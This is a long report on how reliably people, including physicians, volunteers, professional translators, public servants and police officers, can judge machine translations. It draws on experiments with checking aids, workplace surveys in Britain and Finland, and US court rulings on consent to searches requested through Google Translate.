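| Content of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medication | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
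| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was clearly better for the dangerous sentences. In the epilepsy example, the Chinese text described the diagnosis as something like "seizure of seizure" and garbled the name of a short-term treatment. A physician could hardly miss these errors if the back-translation reproduced them. For the painkiller warning, however, the method failed most of its users.

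Even so, physicians with back-translation did no better overall than they had without help, on the confidence-weighted measure that Ki and colleagues later used. They did better than the quality estimation group on bad translations and worse on good ones. Their success on bad translations may therefore have come partly from general suspicion, since a physician who withholds every translation will withhold all the bad ones. When physicians withhold good translations, some patients go home without written instructions they could have used.

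In the 2025 study, back-translation improved decisions about both good and bad translations. The translation errors in the study probably made the task easier, because they were added to human translations. Google Translate only translated the text back, so it had no errors of its own to reverse. For the physicians, it had translated in both directions. Spanish is also one of the languages that machines translate best.

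The later experiments therefore did not overturn the 2021 result. Writers who see a back-translation become more confident without producing better text, but people who only have to decide whether to send a text can use it to stop some bad ones. An office could reasonably treat a strange back-translation as a reason to get the text checked. A clean one is much weaker evidence that the text is right. (Back-translation has also figured in an American court case, over a police officer's question to a driver.)

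### Scores, highlights and explanations

Quality estimation saves the reader from comparing two texts, but the reader then has to trust the estimate. The physicians' program scored each sentence, and the researchers replaced the score with one of three statements: that the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it. Savoldi and colleagues cite evidence that people without training find numerical scores hard to interpret, so showing statements instead was sensible.

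Physicians with these labels improved their confidence-weighted accuracy by about three quarters, though some of the gain may be greater confidence about sentences they had already judged correctly. The labels were also least reliable for the most harmful errors. Of the nine translations that could cause moderate or worse harm, the program labelled two as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of its meaning, including both rated high-risk. It gave only two its lowest label. A wrong dose can have little effect on a general quality rating if the rest of the sentence is good.

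The physicians nevertheless preferred quality estimation. They rated their confidence in using it at work 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the translation system in the back-translation group. A hospital that chose its tool by asking staff would probably have picked quality estimation, even though it let more dangerous sentences through.

Highlighting is quality estimation for single words. In the 2021 experiment, the software marked the English words that seemed to have caused trouble in translation, so participants could read what was highlighted. But the predictions were poor. The software scored 0.14 at finding bad words in the best Czech system's output and 0.37 in the Estonian output, on a scale that combines missed errors and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that the highlights were of questionable use.

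The software had improved by 2025, but Ki and colleagues put the highlights on the Spanish text, which participants could not read. One participant complained that the highlights marked words as wrong without showing what those words meant. When the program found no errors, participants saw a message saying the AI had not detected any, which could reassure them even when it had missed one. Participants who used the highlights rated them the least helpful and most tiring of the four aids.

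In a written explanation, the language model describes the translation's fault in English, so people can understand it without reading Spanish. Participants who had explanations held back 68% of the bad translations, almost as many as those with the question table. But they also became more suspicious of good translations, withdrawing 31 correct approvals and adding only 24. Someone who reads no Spanish can't independently check the explanation's verdict. "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish," one participant wrote. Explanations tied with back-translation and the question table for helpfulness, at 4.39 out of 5, although they led to more wrong switches than any other aid.

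An office could also set its software to block low-scoring translations. Savoldi and colleagues cite research in which users disliked having doubtful translations hidden and preferred a warning with guidance on what to do next. For a letter that affects someone's rights, a useful warning would include the name of a person who can read the letter.

### Questions and answers

To build the question table, a language model breaks the original into facts and writes a question about each. For a sentence about the declaration of the pandemic, the questions might be who declared it and on what date. The model answers each question once from the original and again from the back-translation, and the table shows matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue. Sentences in the experiment averaged between two and three questions.

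The table draws attention to details that a reader might skip when comparing two similar sentences. Participants mentioned small but important words they had missed, and one recalled a difference between "mild" and "severe". A blue answer is a reason to look again, and users can see both versions and decide for themselves whether the difference matters.

Because the table depends on a back-translation, it cannot reveal an error that the back-translation undoes, or a change that no question covers. If the model's questions cover how long an applicant has to appeal but not when the period begins, a change from "receipt" to "dispatch" can go unnoticed. The colours come from a word comparison that ignores small differences, so two long answers that differ only in a "not" could still appear as a match.

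The group given a plain back-translation made 180 decisions about bad translations, first without it and then with it. They were right both times in 75 cases and wrong both times in 52. With the back-translation, 37 decisions changed from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. The group given the question table made about as many decisions, and 44 of them were wrong approvals that stayed unchanged. Both aids helped, but many people still approved the text after seeing evidence of a serious error.

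### Professionals who read both languages

Post-editors can compare a translation directly with the original, so their mistakes are mostly failures of attention. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were 64 biomedical abstracts and social media posts, totalling about 8,700 words. The researchers added 13 critical errors to the machine translations, such as negated statements, reversed adjectives, changed numbers and corrupted acronyms. Some translators worked without highlights. Others saw possible errors highlighted based on a quality estimation program, the translation system's own uncertainty, or earlier corrections by other professionals.

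Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without. If highlights raised the number of corrections by at least 16%, translators without them corrected at most about 86% of the errors. They therefore missed at least about one in seven, and possibly many more, even though they could read both languages and their task was to correct the text.

Ki and colleagues used the same quality estimation program with people who knew no Spanish, and it helped them little. Highlights show people where to look, which is useful only if they can read the text. Even among the professionals, most did not notice the benefit. They reported that highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. The Italian group made more than twice as many changes with highlights as without, while the Dutch group made a third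 fewer.

The experiment did not vary how much time translators had, so it cannot show how many more errors they would miss under a deadline. Translators who naturally worked faster did not produce smaller improvements in quality. That is mildly reassuring, but a careful translator whose manager has halved her time is in a different position.

Professional background also affects the result. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had four translators and linguists and 16 language-technology researchers correct French translations of English scientific abstracts. The groups differed significantly, particularly in terminology and fluency. Bilingual caseworkers are more like the researchers, because they know the subject but may not be trained in translation. The study had no planted errors, so it gives no miss rate, but its scoring method would suit official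 text. A critical error counts 25 points, a major error five and a minor error one, so a wrong appeal deadline would count for more than ten stiff but accurate paragraphs.

### From volunteers to officials

None of these experiments used officials making real decisions. The physicians come closest, since they were professionals judging real instructions, and many regularly treated patients with limited English. But they had to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions to the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. An immigration office that sends a refusal by post often has no interpreter to make up for a bad translation.

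The experiments on aids are relevant to outgoing text, such as letters, notices and questions to a traveller, but they offer little to a caseworker reading a statement translated from Pashto into English. Translating the English back into Pashto gives her a second text she cannot read. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation would not suit people who know only the language of the translation, and that the question table would need to be redesigned. The museum experiment did test readers in the caseworker's position, but without any aids. Its results are a reason to have a bilingual reviewer check asylum statements rather than rely on the caseworker's care.

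Errors were also much more common in the experiments than in ordinary work. Half of the COVID-19 translations were bad, and so were 13 of the 28 discharge sentences. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of Google Translate in which 2% of Spanish discharge sentences and 8% of Chinese ones risked significant harm. Suppose an office sends 1,000 sentences, of which 20 are seriously wrong, and its staff perform as well as the people with the question table. They would hold back about 14 of the bad sentences and about 150 good ones, so only about one in twelve of the sentences a bilingual reviewer received would contain a serious error. The other six bad sentences would go out. Staff who get that many false alarms may well start ignoring them and let more bad sentences through.

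Deadlines would probably make officials check translations less carefully and act on their doubts less often. Participants in the 2025 study took a median of 15 minutes for 20 sentences, with nothing else to do. At that pace, 300 sentences of guidance would take nearly four hours. Asking for bilingual review also had no consequences for participants, whereas an official who asks for it may wait days and have to justify the expense.

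The experiments did not give participants authority over another person, so they cannot show whether such authority makes officials more careful. One reason to expect it to make them less careful is that the other person, rather than the official, suffers from the mistake. Someone questioned at a border may also be afraid to object, whereas a neighbour who receives strange health advice can come back and ask what it means.

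Museum visitors found out within seconds whether a translation had misled them, and those who had been misled became less willing to use the tool again. Officials seldom get that kind of feedback. An officer who refuses an application because of a mistranslated date may never learn of the mistake, even if the applicant appeals and wins.

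## Surveys of public servants who use translation tools

The experiments show how people judge translations that researchers give them. Evidence of how often public servants rely on machine translation at work, and why, comes mostly from surveys. The main surveys cover nurses, social workers, police officers and council staff who deal with speakers of other languages inside their own country. None reports separate results for diplomats, border guards or asylum officers, so the findings apply to those jobs only by analogy.

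### Britain

Nunes Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 people working in health, social care, law, the emergency services and the police. He recruited them between February and April 2024 through Prolific, a website whose users take part in research for payment. Everyone answered a short screening questionnaire for £1, and those who had used machine translation at work could earn £2 more by answering a longer one. He removed duplicates, people whose job did not match their Prolific profile, and 76 people who seemed unclear about what the study meant by machine translation, some of whom may have been thinking of an app that connects callers to human interpreters.

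That left 829 users, or 33% of the sample. The true share in the sample is probably higher, because 998 people ticked the box for use at work and some of them never completed the longer questionnaire. Others said they had not used the tools at work and then described doing so. One had used Google Translate "but not on written text", evidently thinking that speech did not count. The 33% is not a national rate, because the sample was not random and people who answer online surveys for money may be more likely than their colleagues to use an app.

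Four-fifths of the sample worked in health or social care, and only 103 people worked for the police. Police staff nevertheless appear the most likely to use translation tools. Dividing the number of users in each sector by the number of people screened gives about 55% for the police and between 29% and 36% for the other sectors. The police sample is so small that the 55% could easily be off by ten percentage points, but a high figure would make sense because an officer who stops a car cannot book an interpreter in advance.

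Of the 829 respondents who had used translation tools, 56% had used them to talk with someone in the same physical space and 45% to read something. For 78%, the work had involved the public. Almost all (96%) had used Google Translate, usually on a phone, and 58% had used a device of their own.

Respondents most often needed Polish, followed by Romanian and Arabic. But 93% were native English speakers, and the foreign languages they knew were mainly French, Spanish and German, so few could have checked what the tool produced. Even so, 81% agreed it had worked well for their purposes, and only 11% thought it brought more risks than benefits. Although 72% said no workplace training had ever mentioned machine translation, 89% were at least somewhat confident they could overcome a language barrier with it.

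In November and December 2024, according to Nunes Vieira's slides *Critical Language Barriers*, he interviewed 18 social workers from child protection, adult services and mental health. He describes the interviews, along with the written answers from the survey, in his book *Translate* (2026), published by Cambridge University Press. Fifteen of the 18 had used machine translation at work. One of the other three managed people who used it, and another had only just heard of Google Translate. (All the names used here for the social workers are pseudonyms from the book.)

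### Finland and the West Midlands

For *Automatic translation in public services*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the European Association for Machine Translation, İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen adapted the British questionnaire for Finland and ran it in September and October 2025. They analysed answers from 449 public employees whose main job was not translation, of whom 368 (82%) had used machine translation at work. The invitations spread through personal contacts and organisations' mailing lists, and people who use such tools have more reason to answer, so the 82% is not a reliable estimate for the Finnish public sector as a whole. The sample included 88 police officers and 47 inspectors but few health workers.

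| Among users of machine translation | Britain, 2024 | Finland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it at least once a week | 18% | 51% |
| Have used Google Translate | 96% | 82% |
| Have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT | 10% | 52% |
| Usually decide for themselves to use it | 68% | 83% |
| Say their employer recommends it | 15% | 6% |
| Recall a mention of it in training | 11% | 42% |
| At least somewhat confident in using it | 89% | 95% |
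| Would use it again | 82% | 94% |

The jump in chatbot use is probably due more to the eighteen months between the surveys than to any difference between the countries. The training figures need more careful interpretation because respondents reported only whether their training had mentioned machine translation, so a passing remark in a course on digital skills would count.

Finnish users were also often in a better position to check the output. They wrote more than they talked, and most often translated between Finnish and English or Swedish, languages that nearly all of them had studied. For them the tool is frequently a writing aid. But about 50 people translated from Finnish into Russian, and only six respondents reported knowing any Russian. These employees depend on the output as much as a British nurse translating into Polish does.

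For *Reaching multilingual communities*, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez surveyed charities, community groups and local authorities in the West Midlands of England between March 2024 and April 2025. They collected 45 usable responses, 41 of them from people with decision-making roles. Because the sample is small, the gaps in respondents' knowledge matter more than the percentages. Five of 36 respondents confirmed that their organisation had a translation policy, and nine were unsure. When asked whether particular teams relied heavily on machine translation, half of the charity respondents and five of the seven from local government could not say. Some respondents from the same organisation disagreed about whether it used machine translation at all.

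They were also less satisfied, with only 13 of 36 saying they were satisfied. Of 34 respondents, 19 said they used the tools because they had no better alternative, while 11 said the tools served their purpose well. Many of these organisations serve refugees and asylum seekers who speak languages such as Pashto, Somali or Tigrinya, which the systems translate less well than Polish. That may explain part of the gap, though the questions also differed.

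### How one person's workaround becomes routine

None of these researchers followed the same people over time, so the progression from first use to habit has to be inferred from the answers of people at different stages.

Public servants usually turn to machine translation when no interpreter is available. A nurse in the British survey said that professional interpreters "have to be booked" and are rarely available when she needs them. Bethany, a social worker, described waiting on hold to a telephone service for about twenty minutes in a family's living room after an interpreter failed to arrive. A paediatrician had parents come back with one more yes-or-no question after the telephone interpreter had hung up, and getting an interpreter back on the line would have taken five minutes.

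Employees already have free translation tools on their phones and don't need anyone to approve the expense. Sometimes the decision to use one isn't theirs. In Britain, 15% of respondents said that the other person had typically started using a translation tool and they had continued the conversation that way.

When nobody notices a mistranslation, the patient nods, the conversation ends, and the employee counts it as a success. Errors in written translations can last even longer. In 2023, Google's software misread CPC, the abbreviation for the City Planning Commission, on a New York City planning website. As a result, the Chinese version wrongly described the Chinese Communist Party as helping to decide on local projects. A department representative said that none of the colleagues they worked with had encountered such a problem before. That may well have been true, since people who could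 not read the Chinese pages had no way to notice one.

An obvious failure can lead public servants to stop relying on machine translation. A review into the death of a baby killed by a babysitter in London in 2017 records that a family worker tried to text the Vietnamese mother using Google Translate, then tried the tool again during a visit. Both attempts failed so plainly that the service decided to use interpreters from then on. It would probably not have made that decision if the translations had read smoothly but got the details wrong.

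Once machine translation has seemed to work often enough, colleagues start recommending it to each other. Anesu, who works with older adults, called this a "company whisper". She had recently sent a machine-translated text message and then asked a colleague whether that was all right. Her managers offered no further advice. Nunes Vieira suspects that many of the 15% who said their employer recommended machine translation were describing what everyone around them did. Official health service guidance advised against it, and some hospital trusts had said in response to freedom of information requests that they did not use it.

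Managers have reasons to leave the rules on translation tools vague. If they forbid the tools, a patient who cannot wait for an interpreter may suffer, and if they approve them, they may be held responsible for mistakes. But without a record of who translated what, nobody can later find the affected cases, such as a patient's file that contains a mistranslated medical history.

The habit can also extend to work that staff consider off limits. Megan, another social worker, named age assessments as a setting where people do not use machine translation. These assessments help decide whether a new arrival gets support as a child or goes into adult accommodation and possibly faces removal. In the example closest to border work in these surveys and interviews, Joanne had carried one out at an airport with Google Translate because no interpreter was available. She thought it worked "pretty okay"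 for basic details, and further assessment followed.

### Brief and occasional use

Many respondents to the British survey distinguished between small matters and serious ones. A ward sister used machine translation when patients asked what time lunch was and a telephone interpreter for anything complex. A physiotherapy manager used it to rearrange appointments but not for medical assessments. This distinction is sensible when the subject stays small and a mistake would soon be noticed. For example, if a physiotherapist asks a patient to lift a leg and the patient coughs, both know at once that something has gone wrong.

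A short message can be more important than a long one. "Are you allergic to penicillin?" takes less time to translate than an explanation of the visiting hours. Conversations can also move from administrative to medical subjects. One care coordinator reported using machine translation both for "confirming appointment dates and times" and for understanding medical complaints. Receptionists may also need to do both, because a patient who comes to rebook an appointment may mention chest pain.

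Some staff use the tool only for the hard parts. One nurse used Google Translate for complex medical terms when a patient's everyday English was good enough for the rest. This keeps the use brief, but staff then rely on the software for the words it is more likely to get wrong and the patient is least able to question.

Occasional use is a separate matter, because small risks add up. Suppose a nurse translates ten sentences in one conversation each month, with the 2% rate of harmful errors that Mehandru and colleagues cited for Spanish discharge instructions and with errors independent of one another. The chances of getting through one conversation, and through a whole year, without a harmful error are:

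$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82\qquad 0.98^{120}\approx 0.09$$

The nurse would be right that any one conversation will probably be fine, but she would still have a 91% chance of at least one harmful error within the year. If she noticed only one bad conversation in ten, she would catch one about every four and a half years. Her actual risk could be much lower with simple spoken sentences, or higher with a language like Tigrinya, but either way her own experience would be a poor guide to it. A hospital with 500 such nurses would have harmful errors every week, while each nurse considered her own use rare and safe.

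### Whether a poor translation is better than none

Rudo, who manages a child protection team, gave perhaps the best example in favour of the tools. A parent had hit a child and left a bruise, and Rudo went with the police to make sure that someone could look after the child during the arrest. Finding a telephone interpreter took thirty or forty minutes. While they waited, he used Google Translate to tell the parent roughly what was happening, and he saved the proper conversation for the interpreter. Without the tool, the parent would have waited with a police officer and a social worker in the house without knowing why they were there.

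The tool had a limited job in that case, and the interpreter could correct any misunderstanding soon afterwards. An emergency call handler also reported using machine translation to tell callers that an interpreter was on the way. A dementia support worker went further, using Google Translate to calm very distressed patients despite knowing that staff were not really meant to use it. These patients would otherwise need physical restraint and sedation, which carry much greater risks than a clumsy sentence.

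The argument is weaker when no one will correct the message later. Someone who receives a letter they cannot read knows they need help, but a fluent mistranslation removes that warning. *AI Translation in UK Public Services*, from the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), which published the British survey, gives an example from cancer information. The software translated "Don't stay at home if you develop a fever" as an instruction to stay at home. A patient with only the English leaflet might have phoned the ward or asked a neighbour, but the translation gives them a reason not to.

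Public servants often use machine translation when they could have communicated another way. One managing director in health care used it for consent forms. A trainee psychologist who often needed Vietnamese and Polish, but whose only foreign language was French, sent patients machine-translated letters. Neither was dealing with an emergency. A clinic can have a consent form professionally translated once and use it for years, so a better translation could have been ordered in advance. At a parliamentary meeting in June 2025, summarised by CIOL, the translation scholar Federico Federici accepted that software may be the only option for some urgent needs but saw no excuse for using it on predictable, high-volume documents.

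Human interpreting can also be unreliable. Gisella, who chairs child protection meetings, preferred Google Translate to relatives, who may deliberately change what someone says. Jane had allowed minute-takers who happened to know the language to interrupt when an interpreter left out important information. In the London case, the service once booked a Mandarin interpreter for the Vietnamese mother. These failures help explain why staff use machine translation, but they don't make its output more accurate. Josie sometimes used Google Translate to make sure parents understood how serious a risk assessment was, in case the interpreter had softened it. If the two versions differed, she couldn't tell which was wrong, and perhaps the parents couldn't either.

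The speakers at the parliamentary meeting concluded that trying to ban the tools entirely would be impractical and undesirable. Their conclusion carries some weight because the linguists' professional body took part in the event, and its members stand to gain from restrictions on machine translation. But accepting a translation tool during a forty-minute wait does not justify accepting it for a letter that took a week to write.

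### What users cannot report

People can reliably say whose phone they used or whether they remember any training, but they are much less able to say whether the translation was right. 82% of British users agreed that machine translation had helped them achieve their objective, but most could judge only by what happened in front of them. A police officer who wanted a driver's account of an accident, for example, could get one without knowing whether it matched what the driver said.

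In a Swiss study that Orrego-Carmona and colleagues summarise, refugees and frontline workers held simulated conversations through translation software. The participants reported that the conversations had gone smoothly, but professional interpreters who were watching found omissions, interruptions and wrong genders and pronouns, which the researchers would have missed if they had relied on a questionnaire.

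The same caution applies to favourable reports from pilots. Staff and residents at seven Belgian asylum reception centres responded well to a system that translated practical messages into 17 languages and sent them by WhatsApp. Residents can judge whether a message about laundry times was useful, but officials cannot infer from this how the system would handle a message about an asylum claim. The system's developers warned against relying on it for anything beyond simple practical messages.

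The British survey and interviews contain no case in which machine translation directly caused a death or a comparable disaster, but this is weak evidence of safety. A nurse may never hear what happened to a patient after discharge, and an employee who did learn of a serious mistake might not describe it in a paid online survey. Staff who know that their employer disapproves may also hide how often they use the tools. None of the three surveys questioned the patients, suspects or families the staff were communicating with, some of whom would have known that the translations made no sense.

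İlkılıç and colleagues are preparing a survey of people who translate to or from a language they do not know. It will ask how they decide whether to trust the result. To find out how often those decisions are wrong, researchers would need recordings of real conversations and someone who understands both languages to check them.

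## Court rulings and immigration files

In a criminal case, someone may check whether a translation was right, something public servants who answer surveys can seldom judge. When a police officer searches a car after asking permission through a translation app, the driver's lawyer can challenge the search, have interpreters review the recording, and question the officer under oath. The most detailed accounts of such challenges come from traffic stops in the United States. These stops are domestic, but a customs officer who uses a phone to ask to open a suitcase is in much the same position.

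### A search on a Kansas highway

On 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who was driving a car with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Judge Carlos Murguia recounts in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) that Wolting had Cruz-Zamora sit in the patrol car, typed questions in English into Google Translate on a laptop, and let him read the Spanish on the screen. Cruz-Zamora answered aloud in Spanish or broken English.

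Wolting issued a warning, said "Adios", and then asked more questions and learned that there was $7,700 in cash in the car. By his own account, he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed with two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. He remembered Cruz-Zamora answering "yeah, yeah go" and telling him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

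The camera in the patrol car recorded what the two men said, but nobody kept the text Wolting typed or the Spanish Cruz-Zamora read. The Spanish question the court discussed is therefore a reconstruction. Google Translate turned "Can I search the car?" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, and turned that back into "Can I find the car." *Buscar* means to look for something, so a Spanish speaker could take the sentence as a question about locating the car. Back-translation exposed this error only after the search.

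In the recording, after some typing, Cruz-Zamora said that something was in front of the car "because I'm going to look for it", and asked what Wolting meant. Wolting asked in English whether he understood, and he said no. After more typing, he said, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." His remark about looking for something would fit a question that used *buscar*. But Wolting may have typed something different the second time, and nobody can now tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to.

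### The test for consent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A search without a warrant is unreasonable unless an established exception applies, such as consent, which the government must prove. In the federal courts that cover Kansas, it must show that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given" and that the officers used no open or implied coercion. The judge considers all the circumstances, and giving in to an officer's authority does not count as consent.

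A judge may infer from people's behaviour that they understood a question in a language they speak badly. Murguia described two earlier Kansas cases in which judges had done so. In one, the driver had answered other questions sensibly, said "yes" when an officer asked in English to search his vehicle, and agreed again after reading a request in Spanish. In the other, an expert testified that a Mandarin-speaking woman could not follow simple questions in English, but the woman had said in a recorded jail call that the police wanted to look in the back of the car and that she had let them.

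Murguia found no comparable evidence for Cruz-Zamora. Sara Gardner, an interpreter who reviewed the recording, counted nine times when he indicated that he did not understand. Wolting had testified that the answers seemed appropriate to his questions, which is how most users of these tools judge whether they are working. But a person can give an appropriate answer by guessing. When Wolting apparently asked about the driving licence, Cruz-Zamora repeated what he had read as something like "Do you have a driver for the license?" He could work out from that what Wolting wanted, but this does not show that he understood a request to search his car.

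The government had to prove consent, so the missing text counted against it. Murguia also did not treat Cruz-Zamora's standing at the roadside during the search as consent, because Wolting had told him to stand there. Cruz-Zamora testified that he had not known he had a choice.

### Whose mistake it was

The prosecutors' second argument was that the officer had acted in good faith. American courts exclude evidence from illegal searches to deter police misconduct, but they make an exception for officers who act in good faith, usually by reasonably relying on someone else's mistake. The prosecutors said that the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not tell whether a human interpreter was accurate either.

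Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination. He did not think it reasonable to rely on it for consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options existed. (Wolting agreed that a live translator would have been more reliable, but testified that he had not known one was available to him.) Murguia therefore suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors could not use the drugs to prove their case.

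The app is comparable to a human interpreter in that Wolting would have had to trust either one. But an interpreter can see that a driver is confused and ask the officer what he means. She can also testify about what she said, whereas Wolting had not saved the app's output.

Some of the expert evidence was weaker than the ruling implies. Gardner testified that Google Translate gives only literal translations and cannot take context into account. This was too broad, because Google was already using neural systems, which do use the rest of the sentence. Her criticism still holds for this question, because five words typed on their own do not tell the software that a police officer wants to look inside a car.

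### One stop, two opposite rulings

In Pennsylvania, two groups of judges on the same appeal court disagreed about a traffic stop. On 12 December 2018, Trooper Jeremy Hoy pulled over Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only a few words of English, for driving too close to a truck. According to Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, the two men passed Hoy's phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. If a speaker paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate.

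Carmenates gave long answers in Spanish. The app left many of them untranslated and turned others into nonsense, such as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". A large toy bear was lying on top of the luggage, so Carmenates was probably explaining what he had in the car. Hoy nevertheless testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers, though he conceded that the app was not always accurate.

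About twelve minutes into the stop, Hoy used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates was standing outside the patrol car in the cold without a jacket, while Hoy sat inside with the heating on. Carmenates said yes and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead, then gestured for him to open it. The bags contained about 39 pounds of marijuana.

Hoy had Spanish forms in his car that asked for consent to a search, but he never offered one to Carmenates. A form would have solved both the translation problem and the vagueness of Hoy's English. Google Translate may well have translated "see" correctly, but even a perfect translation would have been ambiguous. Hoy admitted that he had not asked to look inside the bags, and Carmenates testified that he thought the trooper only wanted to see them.

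The trial judge suppressed the evidence. In September 2020, a panel of three appeal judges reversed that decision. McLaughlin (2020) gave the panel's reasons: Hoy had been even-tempered, had not drawn a weapon and had not used aggressive language. In the panel's view, the app let the men understand each other well enough, and Carmenates opened the bag without complaint when Hoy pointed at it. The court withdrew this opinion two months later so that nine judges could rehear the case. In December 2021, the court upheld the suppression.

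Both groups accepted that there was a language barrier but disagreed about what the pointing meant. McLaughlin thought it showed that Carmenates knew what Hoy wanted and agreed to it. Dubow thought it showed that Hoy himself no longer expected words to work. Dubow's reading is more convincing as an account of consent, because a person can understand an order without knowing that he may refuse it.

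McLaughlin, unlike Dubow, mentions neither the Spanish forms nor the nonsensical output. Her opinion is also inconsistent about when Hoy asked about the luggage, which bears on whether Carmenates felt free to refuse. In the summary of the testimony, Hoy asks before returning the driver's documents, but in the legal analysis he asks afterwards. Dubow found that Hoy still had the documents when he asked.

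Carmenates had at first objected to prosecutors using the app's English version of his answers, arguing that it was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. He later dropped the objection, and the prosecutors claimed that the trial judge could no longer consider whether the app was reliable. Both groups of appeal judges disagreed, because a judge who admits evidence can still decide how far to believe it. Lawyers who allow machine-translated answers into evidence can therefore still dispute their accuracy.

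### Rulings in the officer's favour

Like the withdrawn Pennsylvania opinion, the ruling in *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017) sided with the police. A federal judge in Texas refused to suppress evidence after an officer used Google Translate to look up how to ask for a search. The officer said *Puedo buscar?* and pointed to his eyes and the vehicle. The judge acknowledged that the phrase was not a legally precise way to ask, but considered it reasonable for the officer to rely on the translation. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way to Obtain Search Consents* (Grosdidier, 2019) compared this ruling with the Kansas one and described the results for police as "mixed".

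The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Texas judge had some evidence of understanding that did not depend on the app. Murguia pointed out that the Texas officer had first asked in English while pointing to the trunk, and that the driver had responded by opening it. In Kansas, the officer asked only through the app, and nobody had a record of the question.

A federal case in Pennsylvania, *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, depended on a different Spanish verb. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent For A Search* (2021) quotes the ruling at length. Trooper Conrad had used Google Translate to ask for permission to search, and the translation contained *registrar*. The government offered no evidence that this word means "to search", so the judge was not convinced that the app had translated the request accurately. The judge contrasted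 the case with *Salas Antuna* and *United States v. Leiva*, in which courts had found *buscar* sufficient.

*Registrar* is a normal Spanish verb for a police search and fits better than *buscar*, so the app may have produced a better word in the case where the judge rejected the consent. Even when a machine translation is good, a prosecutor who wants to rely on it needs a witness who can explain the output.

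The judge had another objection, which would have applied even if *registrar* was the right word. According to the transcript, Google Translate had changed Conrad's question into a statement that he would like to search the car. Techdirt reports that the judge considered a statement significantly more coercive than a request. An annotator scoring translations might well treat this change as minor, because English speakers also use "I'd like to" to make polite requests, but at the side of a road it can turn a request to the driver into an instruction.

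Conrad kept using the app after it started producing nonsense and could not explain why he had used none of his other options, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The judge called an accurately translated consent form, which the person reads and signs, "the gold standard" when no translator is present. Such a form also leaves a copy of exactly what the person read.

A court that rejects a driver's consent to a search may still admit the evidence. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* describes a Pennsylvania ruling of 1 October 2021, apparently in the same case, in which the judge agreed that Google Translate was not enough but still declined to suppress a large package of fentanyl. A search can be lawful on other grounds, such as probable cause to believe that a car contains drugs, so police who know this have less reason to worry about how they ask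 for consent.

Hearings like these examine individual conversations closely, but the number of suppressed searches doesn't show whether most requests made through an app succeed or fail. Drivers usually have reason to contest a search only if the police found something and prosecutors charged them. If an officer misunderstands a driver, searches the car and finds nothing, no interpreter listens to the recording. Other drivers plead guilty before a judge can consider what they understood.

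### A court as the user

Courts have occasionally relied on machine translation themselves. In *Super Express USA Publishing Corp. v. Spring Publishing Corp.* (2017), the plaintiffs submitted untranslated Polish documents. The New York court used Google Translate "in order to confirm certain statements" in them, according to a passage quoted in slides on the CIOL website.

A judge who cannot read Polish is no better able to check the output than Wolting was to check his Spanish. Using raw output to "confirm" what a document says is also risky, because a reader who already expects a particular statement is less likely to question a translation that contains it. The court disclosed what it had done, so either side could have brought in a translator to object, which would be impossible if a judge checked a document on a phone and didn't mention it in the ruling.

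### Refugees' social media posts

Immigration officers use translation tools to read as well as to ask questions. In 2019, ProPublica reported on an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The manual described free online services such as those from Google, Yahoo and Bing as "the most efficient approach" for officers examining refugees' posts in other languages, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, which gives refugees legal help, obtained the manual through a public records request, so there is little doubt about the wording, although the agency had blacked out much of the document.

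The manual covers only the spouses and children of people who already have refugee status in the United States. In 2017, the country admitted 1,679 of them, about 3% of all the refugees it accepted. USCIS did not say whether officers followed the same procedure for anyone else, or whether they were still using it. Later coverage sometimes made the instruction sound broader. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), for example, describes it as applying to asylum applicants, who go through a separate process.

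According to the manual, online services might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language. It left officers to decide when to ask for an expert. An officer who cannot read Urdu has only the English to go on, and can tell that an expert is needed only when the English looks wrong. ProPublica asked language professors to test some casual posts. Google Translate rendered one Urdu sentence, about having been spanked a lot and having received a lot of love from one's parents, as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy," an error most officers would notice.

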